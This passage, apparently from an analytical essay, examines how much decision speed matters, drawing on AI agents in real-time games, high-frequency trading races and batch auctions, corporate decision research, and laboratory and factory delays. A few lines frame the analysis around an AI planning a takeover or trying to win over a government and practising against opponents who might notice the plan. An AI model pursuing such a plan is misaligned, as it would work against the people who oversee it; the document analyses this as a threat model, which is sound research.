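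The limit also applies only to how many actions a fighter can take. A model that needed just 50 milliseconds to decide could watch its opponent for the first 150 milliseconds of each 200-millisecond action, so it would act on fresher information than a model that needed all 200. In the stale-information model of the previous section, the faster fighter would have an advantage even though both act equally often.

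The first row comes closest to showing the effect of speed alone. Reducing a model from 16 bits to 8 usually lowers its quality very little, and here it cut latency from 349 to 222 milliseconds. The 8-bit version won 29 of its 40 matches against the slower 16-bit version.

Kang and colleagues also tested models in a trading simulation, where the quality of decisions mattered more. A model with 14 billion parameters gained from speed, earning 17.2% in a day at a latency of 1,302 milliseconds, 23.1% at 801 and 26.5% at 713. A model with 7 billion parameters was faster but lost money, and it lost more at 394 milliseconds (12.9%) than at 619 (3.3%). Speed seems to have let it make more bad trades or make them on better terms.

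These percentages are weak evidence about real markets. The simulation used the prices of two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon, on a single day in August 2024. It also ranked the models by response time and gave faster ones better prices, with an advantage that shrank linearly as they got slower. The researchers chose that rule themselves, and a steeper line might have made the smaller model's speed more valuable. Setting the slope realistically would require records of actual traders.

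### Changing the delay and nothing else

An experiment that separates the effects of decision speed and decision quality needs a player whose delay can change while its decisions stay the same. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) created one for the shooting game Doom. They trained a small neural network to imitate a script that reads the exact positions of the enemies. They then added a third player that made decisions the way the script did but had the network's delays, because before each decision it sent the network a request, waited for the answer and discarded it.

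On a Windows computer, the script hit with 95.5% of its shots when it played without waiting and 86.8% when it waited for the network. The network hit with 80.0%. Delay therefore lowered the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by another 6.8. On a Linux computer, delay had no measurable effect, but worse decisions still lowered the hit rate by 5.6 points.

The network usually decided in about 2 milliseconds on both machines, well within the 28.6 milliseconds between game steps. But on Windows, occasional stalls made the players miss 7% to 9% of the steps, compared with less than 0.1% on Linux. As a check, the researchers recorded the pattern of delays on Windows and imposed it on every player on the Linux machine. Over 100 new games, players lost 9.8 points to delay and 5.8 to worse decisions.

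Stalls like these are easy to overlook in tests that pause the game. When Shin and colleagues paused the game and counted only whole steps of delay, the network hit with 98.6% of its shots, compared with 83.8% in live play on the same games. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a collection of test games, also pauses the game during each decision, then advances it by the time the model took. Players there completed about 18 actions per game instead of about 42. Because it counts only the model's computing time, it leaves out network delays and other stalls that would slow an agent in practice.

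Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt that carries parts past a camera. Each part reaches a sorting gate 400 milliseconds later, and the gate lets it through if no decision has arrived. The researchers assigned a penalty to every mistake. With a script that always decided correctly, the average penalty per part stayed at 0.03 when they delayed its decisions by up to 380 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds it jumped to 7.52 because every decision came too late. Without added delay, the imitating network's average penalty was 0.84 higher than the script's, but past the deadline the two were the same.

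On this belt, cutting the delay from 400 to 380 milliseconds brings almost all of the benefit, and cutting it further brings none. The cutoff is more gradual when delays vary. With random variation of up to 50 milliseconds either way, the script missed the deadline for 30% of parts at an average delay of 360 milliseconds. A decision-maker facing a hard deadline therefore needs some margin, but beyond that, only better decisions help.

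How often an agent should decide also depends on the task. In the Doom scene described above, making the network keep each action for two steps cut its accuracy by 59 percentage points. In another scene, where the player runs down a corridor, keeping each action for four steps produced a much better score than deciding at every step. The script that the network had learned to imitate played this scene poorly, so following it closely had little value.

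### Training for time pressure

A model can learn to respond faster on the same hardware by thinking for less time. The obvious way to shorten its thinking is to cut off its reasoning at the deadline and require an answer. When Wen and colleagues did this to DeepSeek R1 in the 4,000-token condition, it mostly produced no usable action, and its average score was 0.01.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, had more success with training. In November 2026, they reported experiments with a model of 4 billion parameters in Snake and in Frogger, a road-crossing game. Their method has three parts. The model practises in a game that doesn't wait for it. It receives each new state of the game while it is still reasoning, so it can change its mind. And the game starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, then speeds up during training. The researchers added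 these parts one at a time and measured the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| In a game that doesn't wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| With new states arriving during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| With the game speeding up gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

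The model learned during training when to stop thinking, but it produced no more tokens per second than before. Part of this skill carried over to a version of Snake that it had never practised, where its score at 50 tokens per step rose from 0.01 to 0.60. Most of that gain came from practising in a game that doesn't wait, and the other two parts of the training together added 0.08.

How the models failed explains the difference. In an unfamiliar version of Frogger at 50 tokens per step, the model trained in a game that waits never made a wrong move, but it lost every game because it was still thinking when a car hit it. A model trained to answer within a fixed limit was never late, but it reasoned badly and lost 76% of its games. The model trained with all three parts won 69%.

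These experiments also cast doubt on how widely the two-thread design works. Schneider and colleagues built a version of AgileThinker from their own small model, whereas Wen and colleagues had used far larger ones. The small version earned an average of only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks. A fast thread may need to be fairly capable to use a slow thread's unfinished reasoning.

### Doing the slow thinking beforehand

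An AI can also avoid the choice between speed and quality by thinking before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test alternatives in paused copies of the game, and write short rules for Jev to follow. Jev then played alone, as fast as before. After two rounds, its average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, at a total cost of about $24.

GPT-6.1-sol can reason for 19 seconds about every move, but it couldn't work out good advice for these simple games from records of failure alone. In a separate test with a single round of coaching, it wrote rules without trying anything out, and Jev's score slipped to 13.1. When the coach tested its ideas in paused games and Jev practised with the draft rules in live ones, the score after one round was 19.4. The amounts of practice weren't matched across these tests, so they don't precisely measure how much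 practice adds.

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, took preparation further by having a language model write, test and revise an ordinary computer program for each of 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. The finished programs ran without the model. The best set, by Claude Opus 5, scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.66 for PPO, a standard way of training neural networks by trial and error. The researchers also tested two models that chose every action themselves, without practice, and the better one scored 0.24. That model took about 74 hours to finish all the tests on a graphics card, while the programs took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor.

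Zheng and colleagues argue from this that the trade-off between speed and quality "is not fundamental". Their reasoning starts from a simple equation:

real-time performance = capability − time penalty

Capability is how well a player would do if the game waited for each action, and the time penalty is how much worse it does because the game keeps running. Suppose a language model has a capability of 0.9 but loses 0.5 to delay, while the program it wrote has a capability of 0.7 and loses nothing. The program wins by 0.7 to 0.4. The equation correctly implies that a faster but less capable player can win, which is still a trade-off between speed and capability. To show that the trade-off disappears, the researchers would need programs as capable as the models that wrote them, but they didn't have those models play the tasks directly for comparison. The tasks also came from Gym, a collection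 of simulators that normally wait for each action, so the scores include no time penalty.

The experiment does support the idea that preparation can replace thinking during play, but the preparation took a long time. Claude Opus 5 spent 23 hours in total on its 27 programs, compared with about 5 hours of training for PPO. The approach also requires a task with a solution short enough to write down. Wen and colleagues tried a simpler version in which DeepSeek R1 wrote programs during the game. At 32,000 tokens per step, the programs scored 0.94 in Freeway, where a basic search finds the best route, but only 0.21 in Snake and 0.58 in Overcooked, where the player must look far ahead or guess what its partner intends.

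### From games to contests that last months

In a contest that lasts months, moves may be a week apart. At 54 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra can generate about 33 million tokens in a week, a thousand times as many as the planning agent had in its slowest game. The experiments give good reason to expect that the better thinker would beat the faster one in such a contest. They don't show how much a thousand times more thinking would help, because the planning agent already scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens, which left almost no room for improvement.

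The games also give feedback almost immediately. A snake that turns into a wall dies on the next step, and the player knows why. Researchers slowed the games by lengthening the time between updates, but none of these experiments made an agent wait through many later moves to learn whether an early one had worked. That wait may be the greater obstacle for an AI that builds a factory or tries to win over a government, but the experiments did not test its effect.

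Preparation is easier in games, too. An agent can replay Snake thousands of times under the same rules, and a coach can pause it to test an idea. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible in physical or irreversible situations, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can slow down the physical world to train an agent gradually. An AI planning a takeover would have to practise against simulated opponents, and the real ones could behave differently and change their behaviour once they noticed the plan. Apart from the fighters in Street Fighter, the agents in these games mostly faced traffic, obstacles and scripts.

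A long contest can still contain moments when a quick decision matters, as in the earlier example of two inventors racing to file a patent. An AI might handle these moments as the two-thread agent does, with a fast model that meets short deadlines while a slow one works on the plan.

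## Records of traders and surveys of firms

Stock exchanges record whose order arrived first, to the millionth of a second. These records show how much money latency costs real traders, whereas Kang and colleagues had to make up their own rule for that cost in their trading simulation. Companies decide much more slowly and keep no comparable records, so most of the evidence about them comes from interviews and questionnaires.

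### Why continuous trading creates races

Most exchanges trade continuously, which means their computers process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Much of the trading goes through *market makers*, firms that keep offers to buy and sell posted on the exchange. A market maker might offer to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.00, earning the difference, which traders call the *spread*.

Suppose public news raises the value of the share to £10.02. Every trading program can now detect that the offer to sell at £10.00 is 2p too cheap. The first order to arrive gets the bargain, unless the market maker cancels the offer first. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. It is a priority race, and a lead of a microsecond (a millionth of a second) is enough to win it.

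The race would take place even if all traders were equally fast, because the exchange's computer still has to put one order first. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* that if five equally fast firms see the news, the one that posted the outdated offer has a one in five chance of cancelling it in time. Market makers recover their losses on offers they fail to cancel by setting wider spreads, which other investors pay. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma: each firm is better off buying faster equipment whatever its rivals do, but when they all buy it, none gains a lead and all are worse off.

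Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how these opportunities changed as traders got faster. They compared a futures contract that trades in Chicago with a fund that trades in and around New York. Both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and until it does, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Over those years, the median profit per gap stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 on one futures contract.

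Traders had become about fourteen times faster at closing the gaps, but each gap was worth as much as before. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react could have beaten its rivals to many of these gaps in 2005 and hardly any in 2011. This is what one would expect if only speed relative to rivals matters. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one type of trade was worth about $75 million a year.

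Firms paid a lot for small improvements in speed. Spread Networks, a telecommunications company, spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Light needs about 4 milliseconds to cover the distance one way, so a New York trader reacting to Chicago prices faces a fixed delay of at least that long. If the trader's program cuts its decision latency from 10 microseconds to 1, its order arrives about 0.2% sooner after the price change. This improvement is practically worthless by the speed-up formula, but it lets the trader always beat a rival with the same connection and a decision latency of 5 microseconds, which would otherwise always win.

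### How close the races are

Ordinary market data can't show how close a race between traders was, because they leave out failed orders, such as those that arrive too late to buy anything. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages to and from traders, which includes the exchange's replies to failed orders. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data, which cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

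The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If orders had arrived at random, two or more relevant messages would have arrived within 500 microseconds of each other only about four times a day, so hardly any of these races can be coincidences.

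The winner beat the first loser by an average of 79 microseconds. The median lead was 46 microseconds, and the most common was between 5 and 10. In about 4% of races, the order that reached the exchange first lost, because small random delays inside the exchange's system let the other order overtake it. Races in an average FTSE 100 stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

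These numbers depend partly on how the researchers defined "almost the same time". Their main method counted only races lasting 500 microseconds or less, which keeps the average lead short. When they allowed up to 3 milliseconds, the share of volume in races rose to 44%. Either way, a large part of the trading in these stocks went to whoever was first by a margin too short for a person to notice.

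An average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of them the price had moved against the winner a second later. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of total trading, or £42 for every £1 million of shares traded. The researchers calculated that removing the races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. They estimated that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year, with estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other exchanges work much as London did during those nine weeks.

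Even the fastest firms often lost races. The same six firms won more than 80% of the races and also lost more than 80%, because they mostly raced each other. Only about 10% of races ended with a market maker cancelling its offer in time. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers that traders took in races, so the fastest firms made much of their money from slower ones. Aquilina and colleagues also cite a study of Swedish trading data, which found that high-frequency traders that were faster than their competitors earned significantly more.

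Hardly anyone outside an exchange can repeat these measurements. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the public data feed of the Chicago exchange CME, found separate transactions within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but traders might also be reacting to the previous transaction, or the exchange's own system might be grouping orders together. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the arrival time of every participant's order, which Aquilina and colleagues had.

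### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the races with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and carry them out together at the single price where supply meets demand.

Under continuous trading, a trader who reacts to news in 100 microseconds beats one who reacts in 101. If a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.02, the faster trader buys the shares first and makes 2p on each. The slower trader gets nothing, and would lose every later race of the same kind.

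If the exchange instead holds an auction every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, both orders almost always arrive before the same deadline. The market maker usually has time to cancel too, so the traders have nothing to race for. If it fails to cancel, the two traders bid the price up to nearly £10.02, and most of the 2p goes to the market maker.

In an auction, a one-microsecond lead matters only if the first order makes the deadline and the second misses it. If news can break at any moment, this happens in one race in 100,000. At the London rate of 537 races a day, worth £2 each, a firm that always led by a microsecond would earn over £1,000 a day in each stock under continuous trading. Under the auctions, its lead would matter in each stock about once every 186 trading days.

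The same calculation works for other leads. It gives the share of news events in which the faster trader can trade before the slower one:

| Lead over the rival | Continuous trading | Auction every 0.1 seconds | Auction every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 100% | 0.001% | 0.00002% |
| 1 millisecond | 100% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 50 milliseconds | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 20% |

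The computers and cables are the same in each column, so the exchange's rule determines the value of a small lead. The bottom row applies to a program competing with a person who needs a second longer to react. Auctions every tenth of a second would not protect that person, because the program would trade about ten auctions earlier. An institution that wants to remove a speed advantage must therefore make its update interval much longer than the lead.

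Longer intervals also delay the response to news, because no trade can happen between auctions. News that arrives just after one auction can't affect prices until the next. In a model by Du and Zhu, which Aldridge describes, the best trading frequency is the frequency of the news if news arrives on a schedule. If news arrives at random, the market should trade much more often than news arrives, because traders would otherwise wait too long to respond. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reviews other models, including one in which a typical S&P 500 stock trades best with a few seconds between auctions.

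Making the exchange faster also has mixed effects. In a model by Menkveld and Zoican, which *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* also reviews, a faster exchange lets market makers update their offers sooner. But fewer orders from ordinary investors arrive between updates, so a larger share of market makers' trades are with racers. Spreads widen when news is frequent compared with ordinary trading.

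### Exchanges that changed their rules

Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. This was the opposite of the change Budish and colleagues recommended, but it still provides a test of whether continuous trading creates races. If it does, market makers should have started losing more to fast traders after the switch.

Indriawan and colleagues studied the exchange's 100 largest stocks, comparing the three months from November 2019 with the three from May 2020. They estimated these losses from how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. This movement grew from 4.66 basis points to 8.43. Because the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere, the researchers also matched each stock with a similar one in South Korea, which had not changed its trading rules. The increase was 36% relative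 to the Korean stocks, after adjusting for trading volume, price swings and trade size.

Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because they could now adjust their holdings at any time. Overall, investors paid about 5% more to trade. The increase was concentrated in heavily traded stocks, while in the least traded ones the two effects cancelled out. Total trading volume rose, which the researchers attribute mostly to latency arbitrage.

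Other studies reached more favourable conclusions about the same switch. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared the market with Hong Kong's and reported narrower spreads, higher volume and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a high-speed trading firm, so it has an interest in continuous markets. But according to Aldridge's summary, Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) also found that trading became easier and prices more efficient for shares in small and medium-sized companies, with only a marginal gain in efficiency for the largest.

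Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the switch was good for the market as a whole, but the evidence on who benefited from speed is more consistent. According to Aldridge's summary of Lee and colleagues' study, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. That fits Indriawan and colleagues' finding that continuous trading exposed market makers to larger losses.

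Taiwan shortened its auction interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Aldridge cites research that found better overall market quality afterward, but mixed effects on how efficiently prices formed. The shorter interval may have let prices follow the news without starting a race between machines, since a lead of a few milliseconds is still almost worthless when auctions are five seconds apart.

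Some exchanges have tried a *speed bump*, a deliberate delay in handling orders. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) examined one that the American exchange Amex introduced in 2017. Two estimates of high-frequency trading in Amex-listed stocks fell by 2.8% and 4.6% relative to stocks listed elsewhere. After Nasdaq, another American exchange, sped up a public data feed, the same estimates rose by 0.7% and 1.1%. We would expect changes in these directions if the value of speed determines how much fast trading takes place, but all four are small. The Nasdaq upgrade did little for the fastest traders, who already had quicker private feeds. A delay that applies equally to everyone also doesn't change which traders are fastest, which may be why the speed bump didn't reduce fast trading by more.

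A delay can remove the fast trader's lead if it applies to only one side. In June 2019 Eurex, a derivatives exchange in Germany, introduced such a delay, known as a speed bump. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) calls it Europe's first. Orders that would take a posted offer wait one or three milliseconds, while market makers can cancel their offers immediately. A market maker that reacts half a millisecond later than a fast trader can therefore still cancel in time. Eurex first tried the speed bump on French and German stock options and had extended it to all its stock and index options by February 2022.

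Few exchanges have replaced continuous trading altogether. Exchanges make money by selling fast connections and charging by volume, which races increase. In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading but often copy its prices. Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that in a 2019 review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. It also reports that ESMA has since documented a decline in continuous trading on public exchanges between 2022 and 2025, while closing auctions and frequent batch auctions grew.

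### Faster decisions in companies

Most business decisions aren't races that one firm wins outright. A company that launches a product a month after its rival usually still makes some sales. Companies also take weeks or months to decide, so deciding can be a large part of the whole decision cycle.

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms at a time when technology and competitors were changing quickly. The fastest management teams made major strategic decisions in less than four months, while the slowest took more than a year. The firms with fast teams generally performed better.

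The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. They compared several options side by side instead of one at a time, and tracked current figures on their operations and competitors. If the managers couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice. Slow teams kept looking for a consensus or waited for a deadline to force one. The fast teams therefore probably saved time by organising their discussions better, so it's hard to tell how much of their success came from speed and how much from better decisions. The study also covered only eight firms in one industry, so it can't show what would happen in a slower one.

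The speed-up formula suggests why a few months could matter so much. Suppose a firm takes 15 months to decide on a new computer and another 12 to develop it. Cutting the decision to 3 months shortens the whole process from 27 months to 15. Having an AI make the decision instantly would save only another 3 months. Most of the possible gain comes from cutting slow human deliberation, and a good management team can do much of that without an AI.

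In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts*, Judge and Miller (1991) tested whether fast decisions also improve performance in slower-changing industries. They studied 32 organisations in biotechnology, hospitals and textiles. In all three industries, organisations that considered more alternatives at once decided faster. But faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, which Judge and Miller classified as the fastest-changing of the three.

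This is the most direct support from company research for the idea that the pace of the environment limits the value of speed. However, the 32 organisations were spread across three industries, an average of fewer than eleven in each. In a group of eleven, a correlation has to be about 0.6 or more to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of speed in hospitals or textiles.

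Biotechnology is also an odd example of a fast environment because, although scientific knowledge and competition change quickly, a company may wait years to learn whether a drug works. If fast decisions did help companies there despite this delay, part of the reason may be that they race for patents and partners.

### Industry clockspeed

In his book *Clockspeed* (1998), Charles Fine, a professor of management at MIT, introduced a way to compare the pace of industries. An industry's *clockspeed* is how quickly it changes its products, production processes and forms of organisation. Computer makers replace their products within months or a few years, while aircraft makers may sell the same basic design for decades. Fine compared fast industries to fruit flies, which geneticists study because many generations pass in a short time. He argued that any competitive advantage is temporary and disappears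 sooner in a fast industry.

Clockspeed overlaps with environmental clock speed, but the two can differ. A fashion company may change its designs every few weeks and still need years to build a factory, so a single number for the whole industry is a poor guide to how much a particular decision would gain from speed.

In *Strategic Schemas, Strategic Flexibility, and Firm Performance*, Nadkarni and Narayanan (2007) compared 225 firms in 14 industries to see whether those that changed their strategies more readily had better results. Flexible firms did better in industries with a high clockspeed, or pace of change, while firms that persisted with a strategy did better in slow industries.

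The pattern resembles Judge and Miller's and comes from a much larger sample. But a flexible firm doesn't necessarily decide fast, since it could spend a year considering each change of direction. The study supports the related idea that frequent changes of course are less useful when the environment changes slowly. A company in a slow industry may do badly if it drops a strategy before the results arrive, much as a controller overcorrects when it adjusts a valve again before the last adjustment has taken effect.

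### Whether speed causes success

A firm may be fast because it is successful. A profitable company can pay for a new product without first looking for a loan, and its managers may trust each other more after years of good results. Studies that measure speed and performance at about the same time can't show whether speed caused the success or resulted from it.

In *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) followed firms between 1996 and 2000, using data from 318 chief executives. Fast decision-making predicted higher growth and profit in the following years. Because the fast decisions came first, it is less likely that success caused the speed.

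Fast decisions and firm growth may have a common cause. A growing market with plenty of money may let managers decide quickly and also make their firms grow. Baum and Wally found that speed was linked to how changeable and resource-rich a firm's market was, and to how the firm was organised. Experience is another possible common cause. Forbes (2005), in *Managerial Determinants of Decision Speed in New Ventures*, found that internet start-ups decided faster when their managers had founded companies before. Such managers might do better at any speed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something close to an experiment, in which similar firms had to decide faster or slower for reasons unrelated to their quality. Taiwan's change of rules came close to that for traders.

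Speed can also do harm. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) observed an internet start-up from the inside for *The Speed Trap*. The company's managers believed they had to decide fast to survive in their market. Each round of fast decisions strengthened this belief and increased the pressure to decide even faster. A single company can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the pace of an environment isn't always a fixed fact to which a firm adapts. Managers who judge the speed of their market partly by the commitments they have just made may overestimate how fast they need to decide.

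## How long laboratories, factories and supply chains take

The time a cell takes to divide doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but most physical work takes much longer than physics requires because materials spend days or months waiting for a machine, a worker or a ship. An AI might remove much of this waiting even if it can't speed up a chemical reaction.

### Growing cells

Biologists often have to wait for something to grow. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the bacterium *E. coli*, which laboratories use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing a single cell into a billion takes 30 doublings, or ten hours for *E. coli* and a month for human cells. Thinking faster doesn't shorten these times, but scientists can sometimes choose an organism that grows faster. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt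 marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes and would reach a billion cells in under five hours.

Standard laboratory procedures include several waits. To clone a piece of DNA, a scientist copies it, pastes it into a loop of other DNA and inserts the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole procedure takes up to a week. McCarty estimates that bacteria that grew twice as fast, or a method that needed no living cells, would save a day or two. Much of the remaining work is manual, so robots that worked overnight might save more time.

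Some delays come from not knowing what has gone wrong. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A faster thinker might have listed the gasket among a thousand possible causes on the first day, but someone would still have had to test them.

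### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 planned experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project aimed to reduce the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-up cells (the *lysate*) instead of in living cells. The ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

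In each round, GPT-5 chose thousands of mixtures. The robots combined the ingredients, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and planned the next round.

| Round | Mixtures tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any examples or results |
| 2 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
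| 3 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 3,211 | Internet access, data analysis tools, a rival group's paper, better DNA and better lysate |
| 5 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 7,809 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for choosing between GPT-5's designs |

These figures add up to about 28,000. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 for the six rounds and 36,000 for the whole project. The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier method, which cost $698 a gram.

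The six rounds took six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that once GPT-5 had the tools and the rival paper, it needed only the last three rounds, or two months, to set the record. Those rounds took about 20 days each, so the 20 hours of incubation were about 4% of a round.

GPT-5 shortened planning and analysis. At 50 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning about one plate of mixtures takes 17 minutes, and many copies of the model can design plates at once. Even if the analysis took several more hours, instant reasoning would shorten a 20-day round by only about 1%.

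Most of the other 19 days went to laboratory work and delays rather than to thinking or incubation. In each of the last three rounds, the robots had to process 48 to 128 plates, and people had to prepare the ingredients, load them and remove the plates. After the first results varied too much between identical mixtures, Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solid particles. GPT-5 also suggested enzymes, most of which the researchers couldn't buy. When the laboratory was busy with other customers' work, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for 30 hours instead of 20.

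A laboratory could remove many of these delays without speeding up the biology. For example, staff can make lysate in advance and freeze it. With all the ingredients ready and enough robots to process every plate at once, a round might take one or two days, ten to twenty times faster than now. This would require more equipment and better organisation, but GPT-5 wouldn't need to think any faster.

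The project gained much more from running experiments at once than from running each one faster. Testing 28,000 mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would take 64 years. If all the mixtures in a round incubate together, six rounds of incubation take five days. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, similarly credits the result to round-the-clock work and many parallel experiments rather than to a model smarter than scientists. Ginkgo sells automated laboratory work, so he has a reason to emphasise the robots.

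It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement followed round 3, when the researchers gave it new tools and the rival paper and also improved the DNA and the lysate. The final mixture cost about $1,280 a litre instead of $1,676 and yielded 27% more protein. These two changes contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram. Lysate and DNA had made up over 90% of the earlier method's cost, and Smith and colleagues' figures imply that about five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less of them. GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts, because Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed both.

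The mixture may also work less well for other products. When the researchers used one of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, it made enough of only six to show up clearly in a standard test.

### Factories, queues and freight

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, collected industrial durations for *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026), part of a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. He counted only the time a product spends in production and left out the time a customer waits for production to start:

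| Product | Time in production |
|---|---|
| Steel | 3 days |
| Aluminium or cement | 1 week |
| Most manufactured goods | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Medicines made in living cells | 1 to 2 months |
| Advanced computer chips | 90 days |
| Large power transformers | 3 months |
| Aircraft | 9 to 12 months |
| Ships | 12 months |

Even these figures exceed the physical minimum. A chip plant builds circuits layer by layer on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon, and must complete each layer before starting the next. But wafers also wait between machines, because the machines are so expensive that plants try to keep them busy. In the simplest model of a queue, a job that needs an hour of work spends an average of two hours at a machine that is busy half the time, and ten hours at one busy 90% of the time. A plant with more spare machines would therefore finish each wafer sooner, but at a higher cost.

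Customers may wait years for a transformer that takes three months to build. Binder attributes the multi-year waits for transformers, turbines and aircraft to order backlogs. If a factory already has three years of orders, a new customer waits 39 months, 36 of them before work on the transformer starts. An AI that designed the transformer in a second instead of a month wouldn't move the customer up the queue.

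A buyer that outbid everyone else could get a transformer in three months, while other customers waited longer. A backlog can therefore slow a whole economy without much delaying a single well-funded project, including one run by an AI.

Reducing the wait for everyone requires more factories. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Much of the usual time therefore probably goes to things other than construction. Some plants, including chip factories, also need a long period of adjustment after construction before they are fully productive.

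Sea freight is closer to its physical limit. A ship travelling at 35 kilometres an hour takes 12 days to cross 10,000 kilometres of ocean. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so halving that time would take about eight times the power. Ports can load and unload faster, and light, valuable goods such as chips can go by air in half a day. Binder assumes advanced AI would make transport 1.3 to 3 times faster, depending on the method.

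### Waiting for computers

AI research faces these delays too, even though its experiments run on computers. To learn whether a new method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, and they have a limited number of chips. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for ten days, a laboratory with 10,000 chips can complete ten such experiments in ten days, whether it runs them side by side or one after another, giving each all the chips for a day.

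Adding chips to a single experiment eventually stops making it faster, because training consists of many small updates to a model and each update starts from the result of the last. If each update takes one second, a training run of a million updates takes about twelve days, however many chips the laboratory has.

These limits are relevant to the idea of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that a shortage of computing power would stop this. Sceptics argue that researchers can't tell which ideas work without experiments, so extra thinking hardly helps beyond some point. They add that good ideas get harder to find, so progress needs more and more experiments.

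How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace computing power. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because extra frames are useless without extra wheels. When one input is fixed, adding more of the other can raise output without limit if the elasticity is one or higher, but only up to a ceiling if it is below one.

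Forethought uses a standard formula from economics. If *C* is the amount of computing power and *L* the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today, the pace of research is

pace = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

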